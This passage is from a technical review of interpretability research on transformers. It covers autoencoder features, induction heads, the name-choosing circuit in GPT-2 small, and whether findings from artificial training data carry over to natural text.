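To test whether the transformer used these features, Menon and colleagues set one of them to a fixed value for every token and let the transformer continue from the reconstructed vectors. If the arithmetic feature controlled the output, a high value should make the transformer stop after one more expression. Their four examples required 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the transformer produced exactly these numbers whether the feature was set to its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum. Changing the adjective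 feature also had essentially no effect on the sentences.

The arithmetic model must still have had access to the count, or it could not have finished the expressions correctly. Perhaps other features carried the same information, much as a second attention head can make up for the loss of the first. In that case the feature would correctly describe something in the vectors but would be a poor guide to what the model depends on.

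The features also depended on how the researchers trained the autoencoder. They measured how often the transformer still produced valid strings from reconstructed vectors. With one method of keeping most features at zero, the average share of valid strings ranged from 0.06% to 50% for brackets and from 0% to almost 100% for arithmetic, depending only on how they normalised the vectors. With another common method, they consistently failed to find interpretable features.

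Menon and colleagues then tried to train autoencoders whose features do affect the output. Let $l_1$ and $l_2$ be the feature lists for two tokens from the same string, and let $g$ be the rest of the transformer, which turns features into a prediction. They added the penalty

$$\left\lVert g(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2) - \left[\lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2)\right] \right\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty is small if mixing the features of two tokens has the same effect as mixing their predictions. A gradual change in a feature should then lead to a gradual change in the output.

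In the English model, the penalty produced features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that influenced the output as expected. However, changes large enough to noticeably shift the mix of word types also made the sentences much less grammatical. For brackets and arithmetic, the penalty produced no such features. Menon and colleagues think the penalty favours features that act through the feed-forward network, whose effect on the output is closer to linear. In their English grammar, an adjective, verb or adverb is enough to determine which types of word can come next, but predicting the next bracket requires information from earlier tokens, which has to pass through attention.

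## Do findings from artificial data hold for models trained on natural text?

Menon and colleagues studied two-layer networks trained on brackets, arithmetic or very simple English. These networks differ from BERT in both size and training data, and a finding might hold for larger networks but not for ones trained on natural text, or vice versa. It also matters whether researchers train a network on artificial data or only use it to test a network trained on natural text. In the second case, they know the right answers without having changed what the network learned.

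### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If a story mentions Zorvan, which the model splits into "Zor" and "van", and "Zor" appears again later, the head makes "van" a more likely prediction for the next token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues worked out how such heads operate in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward networks.

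1. At "van", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds to the vector the information that "Zor" came before.
2. At the second "Zor", the induction head in the second layer has a query that matches the keys of tokens preceded by "Zor", so it attends to "van".
3. The induction head copies "van" to the output, which makes "van" more likely as the next token.

These steps work for any pair of tokens, including names the model has never seen. They need two layers, because in the first layer the key at "van" contains no information about the token before it. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to the first token and does nothing, much like the attention sinks described earlier. Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where familiarity with English can't help, and the heads attended to the predicted positions.

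Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for such heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended and copied in this way on repeated random tokens. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. (A difference of 0.4 nats makes the right token about 1.5 times as probable.) Induction heads formed in these models during the same period, while models with one layer developed neither induction heads nor the improvement in in-context learning.

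The timing could be a coincidence, or both changes could have a common cause, such as the network learning to combine layers in general. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer would be enough. They mixed each token's key with the previous token's key:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

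Olsson and colleagues also switched off heads in their small models, which had one to six layers. In the models without feed-forward networks, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In those with feed-forward networks, induction heads clearly contributed, but it was harder to tell how much, because removing a head also affects the feed-forward networks that use its output. They did not run this experiment on the larger series, which went up to 13 billion parameters. The evidence there is mostly the matching timing, seen in about 15 saved versions of each model.

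All these models were trained on natural text, mainly web pages and books with some computer code. Small models trained only on books went through the same change. The induction head finding therefore carried over from small models to large ones, but it provides little evidence about whether findings carry over from models trained on artificial data. These studies used artificial data only in their tests, where it was clearly useful, since heads identified on random tokens turned out to matter for predicting ordinary text.

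Induction heads form in networks trained on artificial data as well as in those trained on natural text. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that three of these account for the appearance of the head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the input length. Its appearance in this setting is less surprising than it may seem, because the task rewards the use of associations that appear only in the input, and induction heads use such associations.

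Heads that behave similarly can also use different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use positions instead of shifted keys. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position right after it.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

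Later studies include some of the missing experiments. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) covers three smaller models, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) includes the medium and large versions of GPT-2.

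| Model | Induction heads removed | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | All | Prediction of artificial sequences fell to chance |
| 3 billion parameters | All | Prediction fell severely but stayed above chance |
| Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B | A few | Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, to near chance |
| GPT-2-medium | Five strongest | 4.7% of the benefit from repetition disappeared |
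| GPT-2-large | Five strongest | 3.6% of the benefit from repetition disappeared |

Induction heads therefore matter in models far larger than those in which Elhage and colleagues first explained them. But the GPT-2 results show that a handful of heads can be nearly dispensable, presumably because others do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* tested this by removing a group of 184 of GPT-2-large's 720 heads in which induction heads were concentrated. The benefit from repetition disappeared, but removing random groups of heads also eliminated 20% to 24% of it. Removing the 184 heads also raised the error on natural text by 4.8 nats, which makes the right token about 120 times less probable. Because the model was so badly damaged, the experiment can't show much about induction in particular.

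Such experiments need good controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a careful design for GPT-2 small. The researchers choose five heads using one set of examples, then compare them with 1,000 random groups of heads from the whole model and 1,000 from the same layers as the original five.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested the two-step account of induction by removing the heads that attend to the previous token, which should stop induction if the account is right. In Pythia 1B, removing eight such heads reduced accuracy on repeated artificial sequences from 4.05% to zero, while removing random heads did not reduce it. Accuracy also fell to about zero in two other models, but those results don't clearly support the account, because one model had started at only 1% and removing random heads from the other reduced accuracy from 4.8% to 1.3%.

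Support for the broader claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning depends on how researchers measure such learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how prediction improves over a long text. Others measure how well a model performs a task from a few examples in its input. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes this ability mainly to function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples illustrate. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three further models, where removing induction heads did more damage to prediction late in a text and removing function-vector heads did more to learning from examples.

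Crosbie and Shutova, in contrast, found that their models benefited little from examples after induction heads were removed. Induction heads and function-vector heads may not be entirely separate. Few heads are among the strongest of both kinds, but function-vector heads tend to score fairly high on tests of induction, and induction heads tend to score fairly high on tests for function vectors.

### Text from an English grammar

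A more direct way to connect artificial and natural data is to make the artificial data resemble English. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a grammar fitted to the Penn Treebank, with a probability for every rule and about 1,600 symbols for phrases and word classes. Text generated from this grammar has roughly the phrase structure of English but no coherent meaning, so a network can't infer the structure from meaning.

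Zhao and colleagues proved that the inside-outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible error in masked-word prediction on such text. They also designed a transformer that runs the algorithm. For a 25-word sentence, it needs about 50 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and vectors of 80,000 numbers. An approximate version considers only the 20 most common kinds of phrase and combines some calculations. It needs 15 heads per layer, and its F1 score on real sentences falls only from 78.8 to 71.3.

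They conclude that models of moderate size can approximately run the algorithm. Compared with BERT-base, the approximate version has a moderate number of heads but many more layers. It has $2L + 1$ layers for a sentence of $L$ words, or 51 for 25 words, while BERT-base has 12. A better design might need fewer layers, but the proof doesn't provide one.

The researchers then trained networks with RoBERTa's design on the generated text and used linear probes to recover the phrase structure. The table gives the F1 scores, with the probe's training text named first and its test text second.

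| Network | Generated, generated | Real, real | Generated, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 layers, 12 heads each | 71.3 | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| 3 layers, 12 heads each | 70.0 | 68.2 | 63.2 |
| 1 layer, 12 heads | 63.2 | 63.0 | 58.0 |
| 12 layers, 3 heads each | 64.7 | 61.6 | 58.0 |

The last column is the most relevant to transfer. Neither the network nor the probe had been trained on meaningful sentences, yet together they recovered much of the structure of real ones. The score was below 41 when the probe used only the starting vectors, before the first layer. A control task also suggests that the probe did more than memorise words. When Zhao and colleagues gave each word a random label, the probe learned these labels from the middle layers with about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the real labels.

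Zhao and colleagues also trained probes to predict the probability that a given stretch of words forms a phrase, which the algorithm computes. For stretches of ten words, a small nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the true values. They take this as a sign that the network approximates the algorithm.

The one-layer network is a problem for this interpretation because a single layer cannot carry out the algorithm's many steps. It still reached an F1 score of 63.2, and a correlation of 0.68 for stretches of ten words. Most of what the probes detect must therefore come from something simpler, probably combining information about nearby words. Additional layers improve these results, but not by enough to identify a particular algorithm.

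The experiment also doesn't show what BERT does. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier probes that recovered phrase structure with an F1 score of 78.2 from BERT and 82.6 from RoBERTa, both trained on natural text, well above the 69.3 for the network trained on generated text. The difference might come from meaning, from constructions the grammar leaves out, or from better training.

### Between artificial and natural data

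Text from a grammar fitted to English is still far from real English. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, built models that can produce text at many levels of complexity between the two. An n-gram model predicts each token from the $n - 1$ tokens before it. Their version, the tree-gram, combines the vectors of neighbouring tokens, then combines the results, and so on up a tree, which has five levels when $n$ is 32. The researchers set $n$, which determines how many earlier tokens the model can use, and the length of the vectors, which limits how much detail it can represent. The tree-gram's hidden features are learned in training, whereas those of an invented grammar are chosen by the researcher. The basic version uses the same tree shape for every passage, so the tree isn't a parse of the sentence.

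Das and colleagues trained tree-grams mainly on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. Given up to about eight tokens of context, the tree-grams predicted the next token about as well as possible. Deep transformers did better with longer contexts, though Das and colleagues point out that better training methods might narrow the gap. Simple hierarchical rules can account for most short-range regularities in very simple stories, which is encouraging for research on artificial grammars. Ordinary prose is harder, and one would most expect a deep network to use something other than such rules for its long-range regularities.

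Tree-grams can also generate training data. Das and colleagues used such data to choose the learning rate, a setting that controls how much a network changes at each training step. The best learning rate shifted steadily as the data became more complex, so what works on simple data may need adjustment for natural text. Researchers could use the same series of datasets to find when an attention head changes its function, but Das and colleagues did not study heads in their experiments on learning rates and further training.

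### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers can also start with a model trained on natural text and choose a task simple enough to have a known rule. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the circuit that Gupta and colleagues later tested. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The rule is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice and give the one that is left. They generated similar sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so only the test data was artificial. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

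Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output to find the responsible heads. They replaced a head's output with the one it produced on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along one route through the network, and measured how the prediction changed. The circuit they found has 26 heads of seven types.

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token | Attends from the second "John" to the first and signals a repetition |
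| Previous-token | Records, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before |
| Induction | Uses this record to detect the repetition in a second way |
| Inhibition | Directs the name-mover heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | Lowers the probability of the name it attends to |
| Backup name-mover | Copies the name if the usual name-movers are disabled |

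Name-mover heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59, and replacing their output greatly reduces the model's confidence in that name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For over 95% of names, that name was among the five tokens the head's output favoured most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This evidence goes well beyond matching an attention pattern to a rule, because it includes what the heads write and how that affects the prediction.

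The explanation has several gaps. The circuit failed the hardest tests Wang and colleagues gave it. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks, even though the model can't do the task when all of those after the first layer are removed. And the researchers could only guess why some heads work against the right answer, suggesting that this might help the model avoid overconfident mistakes.

The circuit also explains only a choice between two names. The replacement sentences have the same structure as the originals, so the replaced outputs still carry the information that a name should come next, and the experiment can't show where that information comes from. The average probability of the right name was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small solves 79.7% of such sentences, possibly because its test required more than ranking one name above the other.

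The test by Gupta and colleagues showed that the circuit also leaves out some influential components, especially the first feed-forward network. The circuit is therefore best understood as a good account of how attention heads choose between the names, but not of how the model completes the sentence.

### Do circuits agree across models and methods?

Wang and colleagues studied one trained model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same circuit in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. For each version, they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

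In Pythia models of different sizes, name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens, during or just before the improvement on the task. Individual heads later lost their function and others took it over, but the overall procedure stayed the same. Larger models had larger circuits. Heads that lower the probability of a name help in Pythia, because they mostly lower the probability of the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 small they work against the right answer.

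This is good evidence that the explanation isn't specific to one model. But the Pythia models all trained on the same data. The researchers also tested for the types of head that earlier work had described, so a model that solved part of the task in an unfamiliar way could have looked more similar than it was. Finally, they compared models of different sizes but not models trained from different random seeds.

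The agreement between two circuits can also depend on how researchers extract and compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs generated from fixed rules. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model and a weight-sparse one. The circuits shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than random selections would, but their lists of the ten most important heads looked very similar. Some heads had equal scores, however, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the top ten. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

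These proofs were artificial, so natural text can't have caused the disagreement. But natural text would make such a problem harder to diagnose, since a difference between two circuits could also come from the wording or from the several skills a task requires. Sheng and Fu give the task with Mary and John as an example. Swapping the two names can make different heads look necessary than changing the sentence template does, and the model's answers don't show which comparison is better.

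One result in their study was less fragile. Some components belonged to the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. Removing these components from a sparse model reduced its accuracy on combined proofs but left its accuracy on simple ones largely intact. It is easier to test what a particular set of components does than whether two models have the same circuit.

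### Which claims should carry over?

Two models can be alike in some respects and not in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which a mechanism might recur:

- function: parts of both models do the same thing
- development: these parts appear at a similar point in training
- position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth
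- relations: they interact with other parts in the same way
- configuration: they correspond to similar structures in the weights or vectors.

Trott studied when heads that attend to the previous token develop and where in the network they appear, using nine seeds for each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In nearly all cases, strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's top such head attended to the previous token. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and attended to the previous token more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more, both between seeds and especially between model sizes. The study measured only attention patterns, not effects on predictions.

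Trott expects a mechanism to recur if it is defined in terms of tokens instead of human concepts and clearly helps with the training task. Induction heads meet both conditions. By this standard, BERT's previous-token heads are more likely to recur than its direct-object head, which researchers identified using a category from linguistics. But the first condition may be too strict, since heads that match grammatical relations appeared in all three training runs by Chen and colleagues. Knowing which verb goes with a noun also helps with guessing hidden words.

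In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study how training produces a mechanism, because an explanation of training can apply to every model that results from it. Most circuit studies, they note, examine a single model, often at a single point in training, so a claim about one numbered neuron is probably too specific to hold elsewhere. They want theories that first predict what a network will learn, then let researchers intervene during training, and eventually let them design training to produce a chosen property. They consider induction heads a success because researchers have followed them through training and across many models, even though later work complicated their role. For example, models rely less on induction heads to perform tasks as they store more of those tasks in their weights.

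Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which the syntactic complexity of the training data determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or superficial shortcuts. If the data can change the method a network learns, researchers testing whether a result from artificial data applies to English would have to keep the architecture fixed, change the data step by step, and repeat each run with several seeds. Making a model larger wouldn't show whether the result applies.
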